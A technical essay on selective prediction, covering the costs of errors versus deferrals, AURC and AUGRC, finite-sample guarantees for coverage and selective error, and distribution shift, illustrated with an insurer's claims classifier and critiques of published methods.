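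Exam-style grading also sets prices for errors and abstentions, often without anyone choosing them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that most evaluations reward language models for guessing. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or an abstention earns none, a model should answer however doubtful it is. If a wrong answer lost a point instead, the model should abstain whenever its chance of being right was below 50%. The paper recommends changing how existing benchmarks are scored rather than adding a few new tests for hallucination.

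### The price each limit implies

An operator who prefers a limit can still work out the price it implies. With a 30% budget, the insurer answers kind G, which has an 11% error rate, and defers kind H, which has a 21% error rate, as if a deferral cost between 11% and 21% as much as a mistake. With a 1% cap on selective error, it answers up to kind C (2% error) and defers kind D (5% error). If a review costs $15, that makes sense only if a mistake costs between $300 and $750. An insurer that loses about $100 per mistake should loosen the cap.

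This check uses the marginal error. Dividing $15 by the 1% cap would give $1,500, which is far too high because the cap applies to an average that includes many very safe claims. To estimate the marginal error in practice, the insurer would have experts re-examine a sample of claims with scores close to the threshold.

In *UtilityBench*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove a similar equivalence for language models that can refuse questions. A cap on needless refusals leads to the same decisions as a fixed penalty for each one. Economists call this penalty a shadow price, and it equals the benefit of allowing one more refusal. The insurer can use the shadow price of a review to decide whether to change its budget. With capacity for only 200 reviews, the next review would go to a claim of kind H, saving $21 at a cost of $15, so hiring is worthwhile. With capacity for 300, the next review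 would go to a claim of kind G and save only $11, so hiring would lose money.

The same check exposes an odd default in their benchmark of 15,000 questions. A right answer earns 1 point, refusing an answerable question loses $C = 2$, and a wrong answer loses an amount $L$ that depends on how serious the mistake would be. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the model should give it when

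$$p \ge \frac{L - C}{1 + L}.$$

The median $L$ is also 2, so for at least half of the questions, if the question is known to be answerable, the model should answer even when its answer is almost certainly wrong. For the most serious question, where $L$ is about 105, it should answer only if the probability that it is right is at least 97%.

Lei and colleagues had language models judge which mistakes were worse, and the resulting ranking correlated at 0.71 with one from 25 human annotators. They then varied the penalty for needless refusals. The order of the 20 models they tested barely changed between penalties of 0.5 and 4, but it changed substantially at penalties of 16 and above, where models that answered more questions did better.

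### Averaging over the whole curve

The usual summary of a risk–coverage curve is the area under it, or AURC. If $R(c)$ is the selective error at coverage $c$, and $R_k$ is the error among the $k$ most confident of $n$ test answers, then

$$\text{AURC} = \int_0^1 R(c)\,dc \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} R_k.$$

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* interprets this as the expected selective error when someone picks the target coverage uniformly at random. The ten selective errors for the claims table average 4.6%.

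AURC weights all coverage levels equally, but no operator picks coverage at random. The insurer with a 30% deferral budget and the one with a 5% error cap both work at 70% coverage, yet half of the levels in the average are at 50% or below. AURC is still common. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) calls it a "popular summary metric", and *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) uses it for a medical referral system.

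A good argument for a measure of this kind is that a researcher developing a confidence score doesn't know what limits its users will have, and a result at one coverage level may be unrepresentative. Traub and colleagues accept this argument but object to averaging selective error, because it gives too much weight to confident mistakes. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, derived the weight exactly. A mistake counts $\ln(1/u)$ times, where $u$ is the share of cases with confidence at least as high as that of the mistaken answer. Traub and colleagues average joint error instead, and call the result AUGRC. Each mistake then counts $1-u$ times, which is the share of coverage levels at which the classifier would give that answer.

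| Position of the mistake in the confidence ranking, $u$ | Weight in AURC | Weight in AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.1% | 6.9 | 0.999 |
| Top 1% | 4.6 | 0.99 |
| Top 10% | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| Middle | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 90% of the way down | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The earlier misranking, which put kind J at the top, raises the insurer's AURC from 4.6% to 14.5% and its AUGRC from 3.6% to 6.3%. At 90% coverage, selective error rises only from 10% to 10.7%.

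Traub and colleagues found a real case on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, where one method was more accurate than another and ranked its answers better but had a worse AURC. The worse AURC was largely due to a few of the method's 446 mistakes, which it made with very high confidence on photographs that were ambiguous or wrongly labeled. In a comparison of 13 confidence scores on six datasets, replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three scores on five of the datasets.

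AUGRC also has a simple meaning. Draw two cases at random: AUGRC is half the probability that the classifier gets both wrong, or gets only one wrong and is more confident in that one. With accuracy $a$ and probability $q$ that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one,

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-q)\,a(1-a) + \tfrac12 (1-a)^2.$$

*Trust, or Don't Predict* (2025) objects that two models can have the same AURC but make their mistakes at different levels of confidence. *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026) reports AURC rescaled between its values for random and perfect ranking, because raw areas are hard to compare across datasets. Lei and colleagues prove that AURC can't distinguish minor mistakes from serious ones. AUGRC can weight mistakes by severity, but someone has to supply the weights, and it gives no separate value to a deferral.

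Rescaling or reweighting the average doesn't account for the coverage at which the operator works. AUGRC still weights 10% coverage the same as 70%. Traub and colleagues suggest using a partial area when some coverage or error levels are irrelevant to the application. As the range of coverage narrows, the partial area becomes the error at a single coverage.

### When two curves cross

If one system has lower error at every coverage, every operator should choose it. Comparing the areas under the curves matters only when the curves cross, and then it can be misleading. Suppose system A has a selective error of 2% at 80% coverage and 6% at 95%, while system B has 3% and 4%. Out of 1,000 cases, an operator who can review 200 gets 16 mistakes from A and 24 from B. An operator who can review only 50 gets 57 from A and 38 from B.

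Operators with different error caps also disagree about which classifier is better. If error rises in a straight line between the two points on each curve, the curves cross at 85% coverage and 3.3% error. A is better under a 3% cap, where it answers about 84% of cases to B's 80%, but B is better under a 4% cap, where it answers 95% to A's 87.5%. The area under the curve between 80% and 95% coverage is lower for B, whose average error there is 3.5% against A's 4%, so even this partial area would mislead the operator who can review 200 cases. The full area depends mostly on coverage below 80%, where none of these operators work.

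*Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) reports such a conflict for the rate at which a classifier misses critical cases. One policy was better at 50% to 70% coverage and worse at 80%, but had the better area. An older example comes from a US government test of handwritten-digit readers. Geist and Wilkinson (1992), in *OCR Error Rate Versus Rejection Rate for Isolated Handprint Characters*, fitted a curve to each system's results. The fits for two of the systems give these selective errors:

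| Deferral rate | OCRSYS | AEG |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.6% | 3.5% |
| 2% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| 5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 1.5% | 0.7% |

OCRSYS was the most accurate system when it had to read every digit, but rejecting digits hardly lowered its error rate. An operator with a 2% error cap could let OCRSYS read everything, while AEG would have to reject about 3% of digits. With a 1% cap, AEG could read about 92% of digits, but OCRSYS couldn't meet the cap at any rejection rate in the fitted range, which went up to 15%.

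Another entrant deliberately gave impossible answers for digits it was going to reject. Such answers made up 90% of its rejections, so its rejections looked unusually accurate. Geist and Wilkinson point out that this raises the error rate without rejection and makes the overall system no better. It can still improve scores that measure only the ranking, such as excess AURC (AURC minus the area a perfect ranking of the same answers would have), but it doesn't lower the error rate among the digits the system keeps.

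An operator with a rejection budget should therefore ask for selective error at the coverage the budget allows, and one with an error cap should ask for coverage at that error. Whoever has prices should ask for the lowest total cost. For A and B, using the insurer's prices and coverage between 80% and 95%, the answers are:

| What the operator fixes | Figure to ask for | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
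| 20% deferral | Selective error at 80% coverage | 2% | 3% |
| 5% deferral | Selective error at 95% coverage | 6% | 4% |
| 3% selective error | Coverage at 3% error | 84% | 80% |
| 4% selective error | Coverage at 4% error | 87.5% | 95% |
| $100 per mistake, $15 per deferral | Lowest cost per 1,000 cases | $4,600 | $4,550 |

*When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of software that identifies molecules from mass spectra, reports both the area under the curve and the coverage at a range of target errors. A buyer who relies on one of these coverage figures also needs to know whether the system's error will stay at the target on new cases. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) measures this as the average gap between the target error and the error on test data.

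## What each limit can guarantee from a finite sample

The claims table lists true rates, which no operator can observe. A real insurer runs its classifier on a calibration sample of held-out past claims and sets the threshold from the results. Coverage and selective error on future claims will both differ somewhat from their values in the sample. The insurer can bound either difference statistically, but it needs labeled claims only for the bound on error.

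### Coverage needs only scores

An insurer with a 30% rejection budget sorts the calibration scores and puts the threshold at the 30th percentile. At any one threshold, each claim in the sample either clears it or doesn't, and the chance of clearing it is the true coverage $\phi$. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the share that clears it among $n$ claims, $\hat\phi$, can stray from $\phi$:

$$\Pr\big[|\hat\phi - \phi| > \varepsilon\big] \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

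Setting the right-hand side equal to a small failure probability $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the margin

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Geifman and El-Yaniv give this margin for SelectiveNet, whose coverage missed its targets before they recalibrated it. (The exponent in their paper is missing a minus sign.) With 1,000 claims and 95% confidence, the margin is 4.3 percentage points, or 43 claims a day for the handlers. A margin of one point requires $\ln(40)/(2\times 0.01^2)$, or about 18,400 claims. The insurer receives that many in less than three weeks, and nobody has to label them.

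Hoeffding's inequality applies to a threshold chosen before seeing the sample, but this threshold is chosen from the sample. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives the same bound for the largest discrepancy over all thresholds, so choosing the threshold from the data doesn't require a larger sample. Both inequalities also allow for the worst case, which is 50% coverage. At 70% coverage, a one-point margin requires about 8,100 claims, using a normal approximation.

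A percentile threshold achieves its target coverage on average, so it falls short about half the time. This probably explains the frequent small shortfalls in the benchmark by Pugnana and colleagues. To be 95% confident of at least 70% coverage, an insurer with 1,000 calibration claims should aim for about 72.3% coverage on those claims.

### Error needs labels on answered cases

Suppose the machine answers $m$ of the calibration claims and gets $k$ wrong. The upper bound on its selective error is the rate $b$ at which so few mistakes would have been a piece of luck with probability only $\delta$:

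$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{m}{j}\, b^j (1-b)^{m-j} = \delta.$$

Statisticians call this the Clopper–Pearson bound. With no mistakes, it reduces to $(1-b)^m = \delta$. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, the insurer therefore needs 299 labeled claims that the machine answered, all correctly, since $\ln(0.05)/\ln(0.99)$ rounds up to 299. It needs 473 if one answer is wrong and 1,049 if five are wrong.

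*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) applies Hoeffding's inequality to selective error, with $n$ equal to the number of answered claims. The strictest thresholds have the lowest error, but they also leave the fewest answered claims for estimating it. With 1,000 calibration claims, the 95% margin is 5.1 points at 70% coverage but 13.6 points at 10% coverage, where only 100 claims are answered.

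The number of labels also grows quickly as the true error approaches the cap. Suppose the insurer caps selective error at 5% and wants a 90% chance of passing the test at a threshold that really does meet the cap. A normal approximation gives these sample sizes:

| Threshold | True selective error | Coverage | Labeled answered claims needed | Claims to draw in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73 | 4% | 60% | 3,700 | 6,200 |
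| 80 | 3% | 50% | 830 | 1,700 |
| 86 | 2% | 40% | 320 | 800 |

The true error at the threshold of 65 is exactly 5%, so a valid test passes that threshold at most 5% of the time, however large the sample. An insurer that requires a threshold to pass the test will therefore usually get less coverage than its cap would allow if it knew the true rates.

Limiting coverage instead also makes the error rate easier to bound. If the insurer sets its threshold at the 30th percentile of unlabeled scores, it uses no labels to choose the threshold. It can then label a fresh sample of answered claims and apply the binomial bound once, without any correction. With 35 mistakes in 700 answers, it can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 6.6%, though that may be higher than it hoped. An operator who uses the labels to pick the threshold can't apply the bound this simply.

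### Selection with Guaranteed Risk

The best-known procedure for picking a threshold under an error cap comes from Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. They called it Selection with Guaranteed Risk, or SGR. It takes a trained classifier, a confidence score, a target error $r^*$, a failure probability $\delta$ and $n$ labeled cases, and proceeds as follows:

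1. Sort the cases by confidence, from lowest to highest.
2. Start with the whole list as the search range, and plan for $\lceil\log_2 n\rceil$ rounds. With 5,000 cases, that is 13.
3. In each round, take the case in the middle of the current range and use its score as the threshold.
4. Count the cases at or above that threshold and the mistakes among them.
5. Compute the binomial bound $b$ from those two counts, with $\delta/13$ in place of $\delta$.
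6. If $b$ is below the target, continue in the lower half of the range, where the classifier answers more. Otherwise continue in the upper half.
7. After the last round, return the last threshold tried, together with its bound.

The final step may return a threshold that failed. If no threshold passes, the search ends at the single most confident case. Even if the classifier got that case right, one correct answer gives a bound above 99.9%. The user can only notice the failure by reading the returned bound. Returning the last threshold that passed, or nothing, would be safer.

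Geifman and El-Yaniv tested SGR on CIFAR-10 with a network that was 93.5% accurate. They used 5,000 images for calibration and 5,000 for testing, and set $\delta$ to 0.001. The last column below is recalculated from the coverage and error rates they report for the calibration images.

| Target error | Test coverage | Test error | Reported bound | Bound from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.92% | 0.99% | 1.5% |
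| 2% | 84.7% | 1.49% | 1.99% | 2.5% |
| 3% | 89.7% | 2.61% | 2.98% | 3.6% |
| 4% | 93.2% | 3.80% | 3.99% | 4.8% |
| 5% | 96.0% | 4.86% | 4.91% | 5.8% |
| 6% | 97.8% | 5.72% | 6.00% | 6.6% |

For a 2% target, the network answered 84.7% of the test images and got 1.5% of those wrong. Test error stayed below the target in every row of the table, but the reported bounds are too low for the stated confidence. For the 2% target, the network answered 4,241 calibration images and made 68 mistakes. If the true error were 1.99%, the reported bound, a result at least that good would occur about 4% of the time, but the stated confidence allows only 0.1%. The ImageNet results in the same paper show a similar mismatch. The printed formula would have set a stricter threshold for the 2% target, with coverage between 78% and 85%.

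### Thresholds that move with the data

The proof of SGR has a separate problem. It applies the binomial bound to each of the 13 thresholds and adds up the failure probabilities to get $13 \times \delta/13 = \delta$. This would be correct if the 13 thresholds had been fixed before anyone saw the labels. But each round's result determines where the search goes next, so the thresholds depend on the labels. With 5,000 cases, the search could end at any of thousands of thresholds, and it moves toward those where the sample happens to look good.

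The damage is limited if selective error falls steadily as the threshold rises and the operator lists the candidate thresholds in advance. A threshold is unsafe if its true error exceeds the target. If the search wrongly rejects a safe threshold, it moves to higher ones, which are all safe. It can therefore reach an unsafe threshold only if it has accepted every safe one it met. Until its first wrong acceptance, it also rejects every unsafe threshold it meets. The first wrong acceptance can therefore occur only on a single path, which has at most 13 thresholds and doesn't depend on the labels. The chance of a wrong acceptance anywhere along this path is at most $\delta$, as the theorem requires.

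The assumption that error falls steadily as the threshold rises depends on the confidence score, though, and can be wrong. Abdaljalil and colleagues give a condition that guarantees it, called rank calibration, which requires the cases in any score band to have an average error at least as high as that of all the cases above the band. Lowering the threshold then adds only cases that are, on average, at least as error-prone as those already answered. The earlier misranking, with the risky kind J at the top, violates this condition. In the paper's tests on biomedical questions, four of six language models had a higher error at 80% coverage than at 90%. The differences were less than two points and may be due to chance, but they don't support the assumption.

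Some later methods rely on it anyway. *COIN* (2025), which selects answers from language models, skips any correction for trying many thresholds because error "typically" rises as the threshold loosens. *Active Spiking Perception* (2026), a method for recognizing 3D shapes, cites SGR for a guarantee of the same kind and picks the lowest threshold whose bound meets the target. Even if error fell steadily as the threshold rose, that would not be enough to justify this choice, because each unsafe threshold tested adds another chance that one will pass by luck and be selected.

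### Repairing the guarantee

One remedy is to fix a list of $M$ thresholds in advance and test each with failure probability $\delta/M$. All $M$ bounds then hold at once with probability at least $1-\delta$, so the operator may pick any threshold that passes. This method, the Bonferroni correction, moderately increases the sample needed. Certifying an error rate below 1% takes 299 answered cases without a mistake for one threshold, 528 for ten and 986 for a thousand. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) treats every calibration score as a candidate threshold and divides $\delta$ by the sample size. If no candidate passes, its system abstains on everything.

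*ShiftGuard* (2026) applies a similar approach to image classifiers, using 250 to 1,000 labeled images. Its guarantee covers every combination of method, threshold and sample size that the researchers fixed before looking at the labels. The 95% confidence applies to the error rate in the population that the calibration images came from, not to any single image or to the error rate in a particular test set. The guarantee no longer holds if the incoming cases change, which the next section discusses.

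Another remedy is to split the labeled cases into two sets. The operator picks a threshold on the first set by any method, then tests only that threshold on the second set, using the full $\delta$. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), which uses a proof checker to decide which answers to math problems to accept, proves a guarantee for both this approach and the Bonferroni correction. Splitting leaves fewer labels for the test, and the operator can test only once, because trying a looser or stricter threshold on the same test set would bring back the original problem.

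The operator can also keep all the labels together and test thresholds in a preset order, each with the full $\delta$, stopping at the first failure. The procedure can certify an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes its test. Which threshold comes first does not depend on the labels, so this happens with probability at most $\delta$. The bound holds however error changes with the threshold.

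Suppose the insurer labels 1,000 calibration claims, caps selective error at 5%, and happens to draw a sample that matches the true rates exactly. The bounds are:

| Threshold | Answered | Wrong | Bound with $\delta = 5\%$ | Bound with $\delta = 0.5\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97 | 100 | 0 | 3.0% | 5.2% |
| 94 | 200 | 1 | 2.3% | 3.7% |
| 91 | 300 | 3 | 2.6% | 3.6% |
| 86 | 400 | 8 | 3.6% | 4.6% |
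| 80 | 500 | 15 | 4.6% | 5.6% |
| 73 | 600 | 24 | 5.6% | 6.5% |
| 65 | 700 | 35 | 6.6% | 7.5% |

If the insurer tests the thresholds in order from the top, the first five pass and it stops at 73, so it can automate 50% of claims. With a Bonferroni correction for all ten thresholds, it uses the last column and can automate 40%. Splitting the sample in half also lets it automate about 40%. An insurer that knew the true rates could automate 70%.

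Testing in order is the most efficient method here because the scores rank claims correctly. With the earlier misranking, it would stop at the first test. A Bonferroni correction avoids this because one failed threshold doesn't prevent another from passing. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) describes SGR as a scan from high to low confidence. SGR's published algorithm is a binary search, but a scan that stopped at the first failure would have been sound.

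### Why a ratio is harder than an average

A cap on joint error is easier to certify. Every calibration case contributes either 0 or 1 to the total, and the denominator is always $n$. Lowering the threshold can turn a case's contribution from 0 to 1 but never back. Conformal risk control, a general method for setting thresholds from a calibration sample, relies on this. For joint error it picks the lowest threshold at which

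$$\frac{\text{wrong answers in the sample} + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

The added 1 allows for an error on the next case. With 1,000 claims and a 5% cap, the insurer can accept up to 49 wrong answers in the sample.

Selective error divides by the number of answered cases, which changes with the threshold and from sample to sample. The allowance from the earlier proof removes the ratio. Each right answer contributes $-\alpha$, each wrong answer $1-\alpha$, and each deferral nothing, and the average must not exceed zero. But with a 5% cap, lowering the threshold past one more claim lowers the total by 0.05 if the answer is right and raises it by 0.95 if it's wrong. This violates conformal risk control's assumption that the total moves in only one direction as the threshold falls, even when the score ranks claims perfectly.

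### Guarantees on average and guarantees with high probability

Conformal risk control also gives a weaker guarantee than the binomial bound. Its guarantee holds in expectation, meaning that the next claim has at most a 5% chance of a wrong automated answer, averaged over all the calibration samples the insurer might have drawn. Half of those samples could lead to a threshold with 3% error and half to one with 7%. The binomial methods give a high-probability guarantee, meaning that at most a fraction $\delta$ of samples lead to a threshold whose error rate exceeds the cap. An insurer draws one sample and may use its threshold for months, so it has more reason to want the high-probability guarantee.

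For selective error, a guarantee in expectation has a further problem. If a classifier is wrong 6% of the time whatever its score, its selective error is 6% at every threshold. Some calibration samples will contain few mistakes by luck, and any rule that ever automates cases will do so after some of these samples. Each answer then has a 6% chance of being wrong. So no such rule can guarantee, for every classifier, that answered cases have at most a 5% chance of error on average over samples. A guarantee with high probability can still hold in this example, because it allows selective error to exceed the limit for a fraction $\delta$ of samples.

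*LEC* (2025) nevertheless states such a guarantee for finite samples, assuming only that calibration and test cases are exchangeable (their order carries no information). The 6% classifier meets that assumption, so the statement can't be exactly right unless some further condition excludes that classifier. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) uses the same kind of allowance but claims a guarantee only in the limit of a large calibration sample, and it warns against presenting this as a finite-sample result.

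Two other papers give guarantees that let the error exceed the limit by a bounded amount. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) bounds this excess by how much the procedure's result changes when one case is removed from the sample. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) bounds it for a finite list of thresholds. This bound grows with the logarithm of the list's length and shrinks as the sample grows, and the paper shows that the excess can't generally be removed without further assumptions.

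Xu, Guo and Wei (2026), in *Selective Conformal Risk Control*, avoid this difficulty by letting the classifier answer with a set of possible labels. Their system first uses the scores to decide which cases to accept, with a minimum coverage as the target. It then gives a set of labels for each accepted case, and an error means that the right label is missing from the set. If errors are too common, as with the classifier that is wrong 6% of the time, the system adds labels to the sets instead of abstaining more. This is useful when a doctor can work with a short list of diagnoses. It does little for the insurer, because answering "pay or refuse" is equivalent to abstaining.

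Their paper offers both kinds of guarantee. The first version, SCRC-T, recomputes the acceptance threshold for every new case, including that case's own score in the calculation. The new case then stands on the same footing as the calibration cases, and the guarantee holds in expectation. The second, SCRC-I, sets its thresholds once and guarantees the error with high probability. It bounds the numerator and the denominator of selective error separately, accepting a setting only if

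$$\hat J + \varepsilon_J \le \alpha\,(\hat\phi - \varepsilon_\phi),$$

where $\hat J$ is the joint error in the sample. The margin $\varepsilon_\phi$ comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, and $\varepsilon_J$ from Hoeffding's with a correction for the number of settings.

In tests on CIFAR-10 with at least 70% coverage and an error cap of 10%, Xu and colleagues found that the two versions performed almost identically. At $\delta = 0.05$, SCRC-I averaged about 2.5 labels per set and had an error of 9.6%. That error seems too close to the cap, because with their 10,000 calibration images, the rule above would require a measured error below 7.7% even if there were only one setting to test. The experiments therefore appear to leave out part of the margin, and they probably understate how much performance is lost by requiring the high-probability guarantee.

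### Certifying error and coverage together

An operator may want both limits at once, such as an error rate below 5% and enough coverage that the handlers can keep up with the deferred cases. Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, certify both from one labeled sample. Like SCRC, their method can answer with sets of labels, so each of its $M$ candidates is a pair of thresholds, one for the size of the sets and one for abstaining. The user must fix a cap $\alpha$ on selective error, a floor $\pi$ on coverage, and the candidates before using the certification sample.

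For each candidate, the algorithm computes every case's contribution to the allowance, which is zero for a deferral and the loss minus $\alpha$ for an answer. Let $\bar Z$ and $\hat\sigma^2$ be the mean and variance of these contributions. The candidate passes the error test if

$$\bar Z + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat\sigma^2 \ln(64M/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{7\ln(64M/\delta)}{3(n-1)} \le 0$$

for losses between 0 and 1. It passes the coverage test if a Clopper–Pearson lower bound on its coverage is at least $\pi$. Among the candidates that pass both, the algorithm picks the one with the highest guaranteed net benefit, given a value for answers and a cost for abstentions. If none passes both, it returns "infeasible".

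An "infeasible" result can mean either that no threshold meets both limits or that the sample is too small to prove that one does. Suppose the insurer has ten thresholds, a 5% error cap, $\delta = 0.05$ and 10,000 labeled claims whose observed rates match the true rates. With a coverage floor of 45%, the threshold of 80 passes and the insurer can automate half of its claims. With a floor of 80%, the algorithm returns "infeasible" because the true error at that coverage is 7%, and more data won't change that. With a floor of 55%, it also returns "infeasible", although the threshold of 73 gives 60% coverage at 4% error. The sample is too small to prove this, but about 19,000 labeled claims would be enough.

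The insurer should relax a limit in the first case and label more claims in the second. It could usually tell which case applies from the candidates' estimated error and coverage. The algorithm also has a minimum sample size, $n \ge 32\ln(32M/\delta)/\pi$, which grows as the coverage floor falls. With 35 candidates and a floor of 1%, the minimum is about 32,000.

In older bounds that use only the range of possible losses, the margin on selective error grows in proportion to $1/\pi$. Yu and Liu test the allowance directly, and their margin grows mainly with $1/\sqrt{\pi}$. When the floor $\pi$ is 1%, the factor is 10 instead of 100. The variance term reduces the margin further when nearly all losses on accepted cases are small.

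On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Yu and Liu used 33,000 images, a 5% error cap and a 1% coverage floor. Their method certified coverage of 27.5%, 80.5% and 82.9% for three networks. The textbook range-based bound certified nothing, because it exceeded 100% at that floor. But when they gave the range-based method a lower bound on actual coverage in place of the 1% floor, it certified exactly the same maximum coverage as their method for all three networks. Their method still certified more candidates, 21 against 7 for the weakest network and 33 against 27 for the other two.

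They also tested networks that label every pixel in an image. On the COCO dataset, with 4,000 images for certification, an error limit of 10% and a minimum coverage of 10%, the certificate allowed a median coverage of 22.1%, while the range-based method again certified nothing. In one of 30 random splits, the algorithm returned "infeasible". On another dataset, ADE20K, the range-based method did better by 4.3 and 10.7 percentage points for two networks. The loss there was all-or-nothing, so its variance was higher, and the sample had only 1,500 images. A valid certificate would have needed at least about 2,700, so those runs carried no guarantee.

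The insurer's errors are also all-or-nothing. With 1,000 labeled claims, the joint certificate returns "infeasible" for every coverage floor, because the last term of its error test is by itself larger than the allowance at the best threshold. The binomial test in a preset order certified 50% coverage from the same 1,000 claims. An insurer that needs both guarantees can do better by running that test for error and using its much larger stock of unlabeled scores to bound coverage separately, splitting $\delta$ between the two.

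## What happens when the incoming cases change or are manipulated

Every bound in the previous section assumes that future cases come from the same population as the calibration sample. Yu and Liu, for instance, don't claim that their joint certificate holds if the data change. A smaller example than the insurer's shows how the two limits behave when that assumption fails.

A system receives 1,000 cases a day. The classifier gets 1% of the 800 easy cases wrong and would get 20% of the 200 hard ones wrong, so it defers the hard ones to a team that can review 200. Then the share of hard cases rises to half. If the operator keeps the threshold, the classifier answers only the 500 easy cases. If the operator keeps deferrals at 200, the classifier also has to answer 300 hard ones.

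In a second scenario, the mix stays the same, but the classifier starts getting 5% of the easy cases wrong while its confidence doesn't change. This could happen if an insurer rewrites its policy terms so that some claims it used to pay no longer qualify.

| Situation | What the operator holds fixed | Deferred | Wrong answers | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | Either | 200 | 8 | 1.0% |
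| Half the cases are hard | Threshold | 500 | 5 | 1.0% |
| Half the cases are hard | 200 deferrals | 200 | 65 | 8.1% |
| 5% error on easy cases | Either | 200 | 40 | 5.0% |

In covariate shift, different inputs arrive, but the right answer to each input stays the same. Neither rule adjusts for concept shift, where the right answer to the same input changes.

Keeping the same threshold doesn't always protect the error rate under covariate shift. On the insurer's bad day, when hard claims replaced the easiest ones, a threshold of 65 would let the classifier answer kinds D to G and get 32 of 400 wrong, or 8% instead of 5%. If the classifier instead answers only cases with a conditional error of at most $t$, no change of mix can push its selective error above $t$. To keep selective error at 5% under every mix, the insurer would have to stop at kind D, which would cut coverage on an ordinary day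 from 70% to 40%.

### What an operator can re-tune without labels

The deferral rate is easy to correct, because the operator can recompute the threshold from recent scores. The threshold can even move after every case. Let $b$ be the target deferral rate, let $D_t$ be 1 if the classifier defers case $t$ and 0 if it answers, and let scores lie between 0 and 1. After each case, set

$$\tau_{t+1} = \tau_t - \eta\,(D_t - b),$$

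where $\eta$ is a small step size. The threshold can't drift far. Above 1, the classifier defers everything and the threshold falls. Below 0, it answers everything and the threshold rises. If the threshold starts between 0 and 1, adding up the first $T$ steps gives

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_t - b\,\right| \le \frac{1+\eta}{\eta\,T}.$$

With $\eta = 0.01$, the average deferral rate over 10,000 cases is within about one percentage point of its target, even if an adversary chose the cases. The bound applies to the average, so a single day's deferrals can still overload the reviewers.

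A similar rule for errors requires feedback on whether each answer was right. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) studies language models that get this feedback from users. In each round, an adversary picks the question, and the system draws an abstention rule from a distribution it has learned. The system then gets feedback only on its own response and uses it to update the distribution. The goal is to keep selective error at a target over the whole run. The insurer doesn't get this feedback on claims it wrongly pays, because those customers won't complain.

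Inputs and scores alone are not generally enough to determine the error rate. The first and last rows of the table can have identical inputs and scores, so any method that uses only those will do the same thing on both days. Saketos and colleagues similarly note that their system can learn from incoming questions alone how often each confidence level occurs, but not how accurate the model is at each level.

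The operator doesn't need labels if they know that only the proportions of the classes have changed. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2018), in *A General Framework for Abstention Under Label Shift*, give the example of a disease that affects 0.01% of people until an outbreak. Suppose it then affects 1%. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a patient is ill rise by the same factor as the odds in the population, about 101. A patient whose symptoms used to mean a 1% chance of illness now has a 50% chance, so a classifier that gave a 99% probability of "healthy" should now defer. Alexandari and colleagues adapt the probabilities with a maximum-likelihood method, which finds the class proportions that best fit the classifier's outputs. The method works only if ill patients have the same symptoms as before.

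Abstention can also make up for not knowing how the inputs have changed. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) concludes from earlier hardness results that a guarantee against arbitrary change must either assume some structure or allow abstention on some cases. Rejectron, an algorithm described in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023), uses abstention. It trains a classifier on labeled cases, then looks for another that agrees with it on the training data but disagrees as often as possible on the new, unlabeled inputs. Where the two disagree, the training data don't determine the answer, so Rejectron abstains. It repeats the search until it can find no classifier that disagrees on more than a small fraction of the new inputs. Rejectron can't detect the 5% error on easy cases, because it has no labels for the new inputs.

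### How much accuracy abstention loses in experiments

*Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* describes a classifier that looked for abnormalities in images of the digestive tract and answered only the 25% of cases it was most confident about. When the images were split at random into training and test sets, all of those answers were right. Under a change in image resolution, 85.2% were right, and the classifier caught only 61.1% of the abnormal cases it answered. An operator with a 75% rejection budget would have seen the same deferral rate both times.

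Rabanser and Papernot found a similar decline with artificially corrupted photographs and with tissue images from a hospital system outside the training data. The more the data changed, the further selective accuracy fell below what a perfect ranking would achieve. They describe the classifiers as "over-confidently wrong" because abstaining no longer separated easy cases from hard ones.

*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested the error constraint on two language models that chose from fixed lists of options. It certified thresholds, with 90% confidence, to keep the selective error at or below 10%. The calibration data included two datasets meant to stand in for future changes. The paper then tested the thresholds under nine other changes, such as new subjects, different class proportions and reworded options. With three training runs per model, each model had 27 tests.

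| Model | Confidence score | Average coverage | Average selective error | Tests above 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Highest probability | 43.4% | 16.0% | 15 of 27 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Learned from several signals | 37.9% | 6.4% | 5 of 27 |
| Qwen3-4B | Highest probability | 55.5% | 7.7% | 5 of 27 |
| Qwen3-4B | Learned from several signals | 55.8% | 4.8% | 3 of 27 |

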